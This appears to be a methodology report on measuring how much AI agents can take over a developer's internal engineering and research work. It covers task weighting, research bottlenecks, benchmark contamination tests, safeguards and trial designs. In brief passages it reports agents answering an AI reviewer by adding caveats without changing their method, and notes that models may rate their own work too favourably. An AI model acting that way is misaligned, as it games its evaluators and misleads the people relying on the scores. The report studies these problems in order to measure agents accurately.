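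Models may estimate task time better when they can see the finished work. METR had a model read summaries of the coding sessions along with the code changes. On 34 samples, its estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of estimates by METR's staff, with a correlation of 0.83, and were usually higher. But nobody had timed this work without AI, so the test shows only that the model and the staff made similar guesses.

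A less direct method is to infer how long a task takes humans from which models solve it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that a difficulty score calculated from models' successes and failures explained 81% of the variation in human time (on a logarithmic scale) across METR's tasks. This can help put different benchmarks on one scale, but it is a bad source of weights, because tasks would get long times, and therefore large weights, when models fail them. The method also can't distinguish between some tasks of different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, although the longer task should get 15 times the weight.

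The most direct way to measure task time is a fresh baseline run, in which someone does the task again under a timer. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baseline runs, totaling 2,529 hours. They calculated task times only from successful runs, and because people often failed the long tasks, this probably underestimates how long those tasks take. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in that suite had measured times.

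Evaluators who copy METR's method to add up hours of work should average several runs of the same task with the arithmetic mean instead of METR's geometric mean. For runs of 1 and 4 hours, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean is 2 hours. A note on the limitations of time horizons by METR (2026) estimates that this change would raise METR's averages by about 25%.

Engineers now do much of their work with AI, which also makes hours recorded in different years hard to compare. A task that takes an hour this year may have taken a day in 2024. If a sample includes work from both years, the older tasks will get too much weight unless evaluators estimate how long every task would take with the same tools.

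### METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers

The hours also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories and compared the maintainers' times with those of outside contractors. Three jobs that took the maintainers 5 minutes each took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A 20-minute job took a contractor 113 minutes, and the result still needed changes before anyone could merge it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, but this range comes from only four jobs, and the contractors did a slightly different version of one of them.

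The contractors lost time learning things the maintainers already knew, such as what a certain tool was for. This affected the short jobs most. The 20-minute job, the maintainers' longest, accounts for 57% of their total time on the four jobs but only 32% of the contractors' total.

A developer that wants to know how much of its staff's time agents could take over should weight tasks by its staff's hours. The contractors' times better predicted whether then-current models would succeed. One 5-minute job was to add simple comments to ten files, and no model completed it in 30 attempts.

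Kwa and colleagues also found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to check each attempt. An agent that can do half of a team's 5-minute jobs saves an average of 2.5 minutes per job, which is less than the checking takes. The team gains only if somebody would have had to review the engineer's own change anyway.

### Pay, wages, delay and model quality

Hours also don't show whether the work was worth doing. One METR staff member looked at eight pull requests made with a coding agent and judged that three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated hours. An hour-weighted score counts this extra work in full.

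Tasks can instead be weighted by price. In 2025, OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. Some jobs required the model to write code, and others required it to choose the best of several proposals, as a manager would. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, and would have earned about $403,000. This result is now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable.

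METR's note on limitations reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the note's author doesn't know why. If the two are unrelated, a price-weighted score will on average be about the same as an unweighted one, but with wider error bars. A developer's internal tickets also don't have prices to use as weights.

OpenAI's GDPval uses wages instead. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an average of seven hours. They valued each task as follows:

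value = estimated hours × median hourly wage in the occupation

The main result is how often experts judge a model's work to be at least as good as a professional's, rather than a share of this value. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6% on a public set of 220 tasks.

The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models with each other rather than with professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with a rating of 1866, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are well within the margin of error. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1600), means it would win about 82% of direct comparisons between the two. That win rate doesn't measure what share of the professionals' work Opus 5.5 could do.

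Weighting tasks by wages as well as hours makes a large difference when the tasks come from both lawyers and shop clerks. It probably changes little within one developer, because most of the staff are highly paid engineers and researchers. Evaluators who do use wages should apply them only once. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which also puts a dollar value on GDPval tasks, weights occupations by employment and sector size because the task values already include wages. If the occupation weights included wages too, an hour of work by someone who earns twice as much as another person would count four times as much.

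Two other measures are closer to what a developer cares about. The first is how long a problem delayed a project, which OpenAI used to select problems for OpenAI-Proof Q&A. By this measure, a three-hour repair that restarts a large training run counts for more than a week spent tidying code that nobody is waiting for. But a delay is hard to divide among the problems that caused it. If two faults each stop the same run on the same two days, fixing only one saves no time.

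The second is the effect on the quality of the finished model. A developer can measure this by training the model with and without a change, but doing that for hundreds of changes would take an enormous amount of computing power. Most changes would also have no measurable effect, so a few tasks would get nearly all the weight. If one of 100 tasks gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4.

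### When the remaining work is the bottleneck

A developer may want an hour-weighted score because it hopes to learn how much faster its research could go. But saving hours speeds up research only if those hours were holding it up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Even if the agent in the first example did its 27% of the work instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Using the plain score of 70% as p would instead give a speedup of 3.3. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the same law to AI research and warns that a hundredfold speedup in some parts may bring only a small overall speedup if other bottlenecks remain.

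The law assumes that the steps follow one another and that the mix of work stays the same. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours a day with an agent that makes coding four times as fast, and spends the other four hours in meetings. She does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much. But the 2.5 figure counts all the extra code as useful. If every hour's worth of coding still requires an hour of meetings, eight hours' worth of work takes five hours, and she is only 1.6 times as fast.

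Waiting for computers has the same effect. An experiment that takes two days to write and five days to run still takes five days if an agent writes it instantly.

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all his economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

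Even "output" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold gain could mean the company would value its AI tools as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. That much extra labor would not make research four times as fast if the company lacked the computing power to test the new ideas.

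According to METR's note, estimating the speedup itself would require evaluators to record how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand.

### Reporting each group of tasks

No choice of weights solves the bottleneck problem, so evaluators should publish results for each group of tasks alongside any overall score. In this table, the first agent is the one from the earlier example, and the second has the same hour-weighted score.

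| | 1-hour items | 4-hour items | 40-hour items | Plain score | Weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 54 of 60 | 15 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 70% | 27% |
| Second agent | 34 of 60 | 10 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 46% | 27% |

The first agent is clearly better at short tasks. The second may be better at long ones, but a difference of one task doesn't show that. An agent that solves 1 of 10 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If the first agent's true rate on forty-hour tasks were 40% and its other rates stayed the same, its hour-weighted score would be 47%.

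Besides grouping tasks by length, a developer worried about bottlenecks should label each task, before running any model, by whether it was holding up a project. If an agent solves 10% of the tasks that were holding up a project and 80% of the rest, it will free up a lot of staff time without getting the next model finished much sooner.

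## Keeping answers out of the model's training

Contamination can inflate a model's score no matter how evaluators weight the tasks. The risk is especially high for tasks drawn from a developer's own work, because the company that holds the answers also trains the model.

### How a fix reaches the model

The six-line fix for the training job that ran out of memory could reach the company's next model in at least four ways.

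| Route | What the model might learn from |
|---|---|
| Internal code | Today's validation code, which already contains the fix |
| Training environments, where a model practices on tasks and earns a reward for passing tests | The old code and the engineer's own test, perhaps many times over |
| Recorded agent sessions | A colleague's conversation with a coding agent about the crash, or an earlier model's attempt at the evaluation task |
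| Internal documents | The ticket, the review comments, or a guide that tells new staff not to keep intermediate results during validation |

Leaving the pull request out of the training data would achieve little, since every later copy of the code contains the fix.

OpenAI writes that many model providers train on the open-source repositories that SWE-bench draws its problems from. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it looked for memorized problems in three SWE-bench test sets and excluded them from its headline scores. Cognition reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its training tasks share no repositories with SWE-Bench Pro.

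These statements are all about tests built outside the company, so they don't show whether any of the three developers trains on its own repositories, on environments built from them, or on its staff's agent sessions. A developer that publishes a score on internal work should say whether it trains on each of these, because readers can't safely assume either answer.

Cognition's rule of excluding whole repositories is stricter than excluding single tasks. But a company that keeps most of its code in one repository would have to give up training on that code to apply the rule to an internal evaluation.

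### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected working solutions over details of the code. One such test imported a function, "get_annotation", whose name wasn't in the prompt. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't specified in the prompt. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

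These faults helped expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the prompt didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that the web framework Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the exact fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash needed little more than the task's ID as a prompt.

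OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

### Knowing the code or remembering the fix

A model trained on a company's code can find the validation code and existing helper functions without searching for them. This familiarity is part of its real ability at that company, because it would help just as much with new tickets. Reproducing a memorized six-line fix from an old ticket is not part of that ability, because nobody will need that fix again.

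Whether evaluators should remove the effect of familiarity depends on what they want to know.

| Question | Familiarity with the code | Memory of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| How much of our work could this model take over? | Keep | Remove |
| Could this model speed up our research enough to cross a safety threshold? | Keep | Remove |
| Would it do as well at another company? | Remove | Remove |
| Is it a better engineer in general than a competitor's model? | Remove | Remove |

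Old tasks can also make a model more familiar with the code than it would be in real use. A model trained on this year's code has learned functions and settings that didn't exist when an engineer did last year's work, as GPT-5.2 had with "edit_only". On new work, its training data would be some months out of date. The best tasks for the first two questions therefore use codebases the model was trained on, but come from work done after its training data ends.

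### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, the data company that made SWE-Bench Pro, tried to limit contamination in two ways. It took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. The *SWE-Bench Pro* paper argues that these licenses make the code unlikely to appear in proprietary models' training data. For the startup tasks, Scale bought private code.

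A license may discourage training on code, but it doesn't show that nobody trained on it. When OpenAI prompted models with questions about SWE-Bench Pro, it found some contamination, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

In the first results on Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the startup tasks. GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists more recent scores from both of Scale's leaderboards on its own *SWE-Bench Pro* page. These four models ran in the same type of harness on both sets:

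| Model | Public tasks | Startup tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Each gap has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. Morph also lists much larger gaps for older models, but some are misleading. For example, it compares GPT-5's 14.9% on startup tasks with a public score of 41.8% from a later run with different settings.

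Contamination is only one possible reason for the gaps. The startup tasks may be harder, or the models may have learned more about the public projects without memorizing any fixes. In its paper, Scale points to the difficulty of navigating company code, but on its leaderboard it emphasizes that the models had not seen the code before. Some public scores may also be too high because agents read the fix in the repository's history.

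The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark because so many tasks were broken. After Dan and colleagues repaired the public set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of it. In October, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2%.

Those scores can't show how much the models have memorized, because the public fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues repaired only the public tasks, so there are no comparable new scores for private code.

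### Tests for contamination

A developer can search its own training data for the text of a fix, which outsiders can't do. But a search for exact text will miss a paraphrase in a chat or a guide, so the developer also needs to test the model.

The simplest test is to prompt the model for details it may have memorized. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the ID of a SWE-bench Verified task and a small part of the issue, then revealed more in each round. People checked whether the replies contained details the model hadn't yet received. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and gave details of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

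The higher figure appears to include cases where a model named only the right file or function, which it could often guess from knowing the project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53% of the time on code outside the benchmark. Evaluators should therefore ask for something the model could not guess, such as the exact wording of a comment. Even then, a model that fails to recall the fix on request may still remember it when it sees the code.

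Evaluators can also compare the agent's code with the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole programs based on public repositories. It divides the code into tokens, such as names and symbols, and looks at every run of 12 in a row:

containment = runs that also occur in the original / all runs in the model's code

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded a 50% match on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. A match this large in a whole program is strong evidence of memorization. It would be weak evidence in a six-line fix, which two engineers could easily write the same way. The test also misses cases where a model remembers the idea but writes it differently. *SWE Atlas* found little similarity between passing solutions and the reference changes, but cautions that this doesn't rule out memorization.

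A third test alters the task. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code around the fix without changing what it did. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

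Renaming had the largest effect. On its own, it lowered the scores of the three models that attempted the full set by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while no other change lowered scores by more than 3.4. The agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps exploring the code. On one Django task, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch. This suggests that renaming lowered scores mainly by making the projects unfamiliar to the models, although new names could also keep a model from recognizing a problem whose fix it has memorized.

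Altered tasks may also just be harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it scored 17.27% both with and without the changes. But that is only 19 solved tasks. On the older tasks, the model lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss here would be about five tasks, which is small enough for chance to hide.

A developer that wants to preserve the effect of familiarity should keep the names but change the problem so that the old fix no longer works. In the arithmetic example, the new model wrote "1,024" and the engineer made the answer checker ignore commas. Evaluators could change the recorded answers to "1 024", with a space. The remembered fix will then fail, and an agent will have to diagnose the problem to find the space.

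Marker strings, also called canary strings, are unique pieces of random text that evaluators put in every task file. Training teams can then filter out any file that contains one. If a model can later complete the string, some of the files probably got into its training data. But the original ticket, merged change and chat have no marker because they are older than the evaluation, and a few lines copied from a task file won't include it either. A model that can't complete the string may therefore still know the fix.

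Faulty tasks can also help evaluators spot models that may have trained on the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose hidden test requires a wrong answer. The project's engineers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and they corrected it only later. A model that passes the test has reproduced their mistake, possibly from memory. Evaluators could include a few such tasks without scoring them and check whether the model passes.

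### How a change in difficulty imitates contamination

The most familiar test for contamination compares a model's results on tasks from before and after the end of its training data, assuming that both groups are equally hard. The SWE-bench paper reported that difficulty didn't correlate with a task's date, and *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites this as an argument that contamination is limited. But the best model in the SWE-bench paper solved fewer than 6% of the tasks even with the most help, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The finding also isn't evidence about other companies' code.

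Suppose a model's training data ends on March 31, and evaluators test it on 200 changes that engineers merged before that date and 200 they merged after it.

| Tasks solved | Before March 31 | After March 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 105 of 150 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Large changes | 15 of 50 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |

The score falls by 14 points between the earlier and later changes, with a margin of error of about 10, probably because the later group contains more large changes. In April, the staff began giving most small changes to agents, and the evaluators sampled only changes written by people. The model does equally well on small changes in both periods, and equally well on large ones, so the drop isn't good evidence that it remembered the older fixes.

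Comparing changes of the same size solves the problem here, but evaluators can't measure everything that makes a task hard. They can also run an older model whose training ended before both periods, so it can't remember any of the fixes:

contamination estimate = newer model's drop − older model's drop

If the older model also drops 14 points, from 50% to 36%, the estimate is zero. If it drops only 4 points, to 46%, the estimate is 10 points. With 200 tasks per period, however, the margin of error could be as large as 14 points, so even that result wouldn't be conclusive. The method also assumes that the harder tasks affect both models equally.

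A change in difficulty can hide contamination too. If the newer tasks are easier, a model may score the same in both periods even though it has memorized some of the older fixes. Evaluators also need to divide the periods at the date when the developer last collected any kind of training data. If a developer stops collecting code in March but keeps adding agent sessions until August, only work from after August is safely new.

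### Safeguards

The first safeguard is an exclusion list that training teams must check before every training run. For each task, it should cover the ticket, the merged change, related chats and documents, every agent session on the problem, and training environments built from the same work. The list mustn't give the answers away, so the people who keep it can search the training data themselves and report only which files to remove.

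An exclusion list works poorly for code, because a fix remains in every later version of the codebase. It is simpler to set a date after which no internal code goes into training, and to take the evaluation tasks from work done after that date. However, the model's knowledge of the codebase will become outdated, which could make it less useful to the staff.

The people who train the models should not hold the tasks. Training teams should receive scores but not prompts, tests or logs, since the log of a successful attempt contains a working solution. The number of scores they receive should also be limited. If a team tests 20 versions of a model, and each has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the best score will be about 59% on average, although no version is better than the others. Evaluators should therefore reserve some tasks for the final version.

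Each task also needs a retirement date. Scale Labs features a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. A developer could rarely build a new evaluation for every model, but it can retire a task before training any model on data from after the fix. Retired tasks can still be used to measure contamination.

Retiring tasks requires a constant supply of new ones. An evaluation with 200 tasks that each last six months needs 400 new tasks a year. At the 40 hours per task that Cognition spent on FrontierCode, that is 16,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about eight people. A mostly automatic process would take much less labor, and testing agents on work as it arrives would leave less time for a fix to leak.

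Writing new problems also keeps answers out of training data, but these problems are less closely linked to the staff's real work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks written by experts, keeps 76 of them private, and checks them for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets.

No safeguard is complete, so developers should also publish their checks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should report its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For an internal evaluation, that subset would be work that staff finished after the developer last added to the model's training data. If a model scores 60% on all the tasks and 48% on that subset, the developer should base its decisions on the 48%, unless it can show that the newer tasks are harder.

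## Testing on past work or on incoming work

The surest way to keep an answer out of a model's training data is to test the model before anyone has found the answer. A prospective evaluation does this by using new work as it arrives. Almost all the evaluations described so far are retrospective, meaning they use finished work.

| | Past work | Incoming work |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The merged change | None until someone finishes the job |
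| Testing the next model | Run the same tasks again | Seldom possible, because the team has moved on |
| Contamination | Gets worse as the fix spreads | The fix doesn't exist yet |
| Match with current work | Gets worse every month | Good, unless staff choose what the agent gets |
| Environment | A reconstruction, often with parts missing | The real one |
| Main expense | Preparing the tasks | Engineers' time in every round |

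Being able to repeat a test matters most when a developer compares two models. Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 60 of the same 100, including 15 that the old model failed. The margin of error on the 10-point improvement is about 9 points. If each model instead gets its own 100 tickets, the margin is about 14 points, and reducing it to 9 would take roughly 260 tickets per model.

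But past work goes out of date, even if no answers leak. If a developer has replaced its training framework, last year's tasks test agents on code it no longer uses. Such tasks can still show which of two models is better, but they are a poor guide to how much of the developer's current work either could do.

### The agent and an engineer take the same ticket

The prospective design closest to an ordinary evaluation has an agent attempt a new ticket while an engineer does it as usual.

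1. A program picks new tickets at random, before anyone decides whether to give them to an agent.
2. When an engineer starts on one of these tickets, the program saves a snapshot of the code, logs, chat and dashboards.
3. The agent works on a copy. It can't see the engineer's work, and she can't see its work.
4. The engineer finishes the job or gives up, and records her hours.
5. A second engineer reviews both results without knowing which is which.

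This design includes abandoned tickets, which merged changes leave out. It also preserves logs and old tools that the developer would otherwise soon delete. Its main weakness is that engineers now use AI for much of their own work. If an engineer gets help from the model being tested, the evaluators are partly comparing the model with itself, so they should at least record how the engineer used it.

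*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* applies a similar design, called a shadow evaluation, to research questions. The researchers found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a model for tables can handle. Each team gave an agent a central question from its paper, without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The teams had already finished their own studies, so the test wasn't fully prospective, but the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them on the web.

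Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use and additional credits for GPUs. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), their papers scored 2 and 1. The agents began with hypotheses much like the teams' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use. The setup's AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

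The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw many of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, and two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

The graders knew more about the questions than any outside reviewer could, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which may have biased them. A developer could reduce the graders' possible bias by having a second human team work on the same question, then grading both papers without names. That would be expensive for a study lasting months, but feasible for one lasting a week.

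Before the experiments, twelve of the paper's coauthors predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved every error except a bug in the harness. Collecting predictions takes little time, and it shows whether the company learned anything from an evaluation beyond what its experts already believed.

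### Randomly deciding who may use AI

Evaluators can run a randomized trial to measure how much an agent helps the engineer who uses it. Having the agent work alone on a copy doesn't measure this.

1. Engineers list their upcoming tickets, split large ones into pieces that take an hour or two, and predict how long each will take with and without AI.
2. For each ticket, a program randomly decides whether the engineer may use AI.
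3. The engineers do the work and record their time.
4. The evaluators compare the two groups of tickets, taking the predictions into account.

The predictions matter because some tickets take far longer than others. Suppose the times typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If AI had no effect, chance alone could easily produce anything from a 22% decrease in time to a 28% increase in a trial with 246 tickets. If the predictions explain half of the variation, adjusting for them narrows that range to between a 16% decrease and a 19% increase.

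METR ran a trial of this kind with 246 tasks between February and June 2025. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. This was the study mentioned earlier, in which developers were 19% slower with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 40%) but thought they were faster. The trial mostly tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it isn't evidence about current agents.

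In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers. In February 2026, it announced that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers were declining to take part, as they didn't want to work without AI even on some of their tasks (METR, 2026). METR thinks this probably made the measured speedup too small.

This effect can be large. Suppose AI cuts working time by 60% for ten engineers and by 10% for ten others, an average of 35%. If eight of the first ten refuse to join the trial, the average among the remaining twelve is about 18%.

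Some people reported that the second trial found an 18% productivity gain, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR didn't draw that conclusion. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

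Few engineers would object to a trial that compares two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

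Giving everyone the same task removes the differences between tickets, but the result may apply only to that task. A developer could make the same comparison on incoming work by randomly assigning each new ticket to the old or the new model. This would measure how much the new model adds over the old one, but not how much faster staff work than they would without AI. Measuring that may soon be impossible, because it requires people willing to work without AI.

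### Scoring the work that staff already delegate

A developer can examine the sessions in which its staff gave real work to agents, instead of setting up an experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

1. Collect the sessions from a certain period, or a random sample of them.
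2. Label the type of work in each, and estimate how long a person would have needed.
3. Look for evidence of the outcome, such as a merged change, a completed training run, or a message from the researcher that the result was wrong.
4. Count the interventions, meaning the times when a person had to correct the agent or take over.
5. Calculate success rates by type and length of task, and have people check a random sample of the labels.

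OpenAI published results from this method in September 2026. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether other agents succeeded, on tasks where it could find out what happened. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but the agents still needed a lot of guidance. In the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

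The score can change by a factor of two or more depending on whether evaluators give agents credit for tasks they completed after an intervention. Suppose agents complete 40 of 100 tasks, 22 of them after an intervention. The success rate is 40% if evaluators count those 22 as successes and 18% if they count them as failures.

OpenAI's November 2026 report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The success rates given earlier come from this report. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates for monitoring training runs (79%) and writing the code that runs finished models (25%) cover August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so these figures don't isolate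 improvements in the models.

A change in the mix of tasks alone could produce most of an increase like this. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks all year. If monitoring grows from 20% of delegated tasks in March to 60% in October, and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI's September post shows that the mix of work agents did changed between January and August. In January, their main use was writing code for research and infrastructure, measured by the amount of text they processed or wrote. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output.

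Evaluators can correct for changes between types of work by keeping the shares fixed:

adjusted rate = Σ (share of type k in March × success rate for type k in October)

In the example, the adjusted rate for October is 36%, the same as in March. But the formula can't correct for changes within a type. As researchers learn which monitoring jobs agents do well, they may delegate only those, and the success rate will rise. They may also come to trust agents with harder jobs, which could lower the rate even if the agents improve.

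Sessions with an unclear outcome are another source of error. OpenAI leaves them out, which is reasonable if they resemble the rest. If 30 of 100 sessions are unclear and agents succeed in 46% of the other 70, or about 32 sessions, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from about 32% to 62%. The September post also doesn't report how often the classifier's judgments match people's.

The person who writes the request also affects the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A success rate from sessions with OpenAI's researchers therefore partly reflects how well those researchers choose and describe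 tasks.

Finally, the sessions leave out everything that staff do themselves. If researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of those, agents do 23% of all such tasks on their own.

### Anthropic's automation index

With its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic tries to measure AI's share of all the company's research and development, including work that staff don't delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the index alongside measurements of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

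According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

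Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI counts how often agents succeed without intervention at tasks people gave them. Anthropic estimates how much of its work Claude leads, and a person may intervene in that work. Anthropic's success rate on delegated tasks could be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

The index weights tasks by human working time. A developer that copies it should use the time each task would take without AI. Suppose two tasks would each take ten hours by hand, and Claude leads one, which then takes an engineer only an hour to supervise. Claude has led half of the work if tasks are weighted by their time without AI, but only 9% (1 of 11 hours) if they are weighted by the time people actually spent.

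Claude produces some of the ratings behind the index. Models may favor their own work, and changing the model that does the rating can also distort comparisons over time. If a newer version of Claude rates the August sessions more generously than an older version rated the February ones, the index will rise even if nothing else has changed. To check for this, evaluators can have the newer version rate the February sessions again. They should also have people rate a random sample from both months.

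Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators inside the company enough access to monitor measurements like these, but the evaluators may not be able to publish all their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### From an alert to a finished fix

Evaluators can sometimes follow incoming work until it is clear what the staff used. OpenAI's Performance Factory assigns agents to investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT and propose fixes. OpenAI described the system in November 2026, in a post with a section titled "Fixing the regression is the hard part". Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) gives these figures for just over three months, with VentureBeat as the source for the numbers of fixes:

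| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | More than 1,700 |
| Cause found | More than 600 |
| Fix proposed | About 400 |
| Shipped fix matched the agent's suggestion or drew on it | About 50 |
| Fix shipped exactly as the agent wrote it | About 15 |

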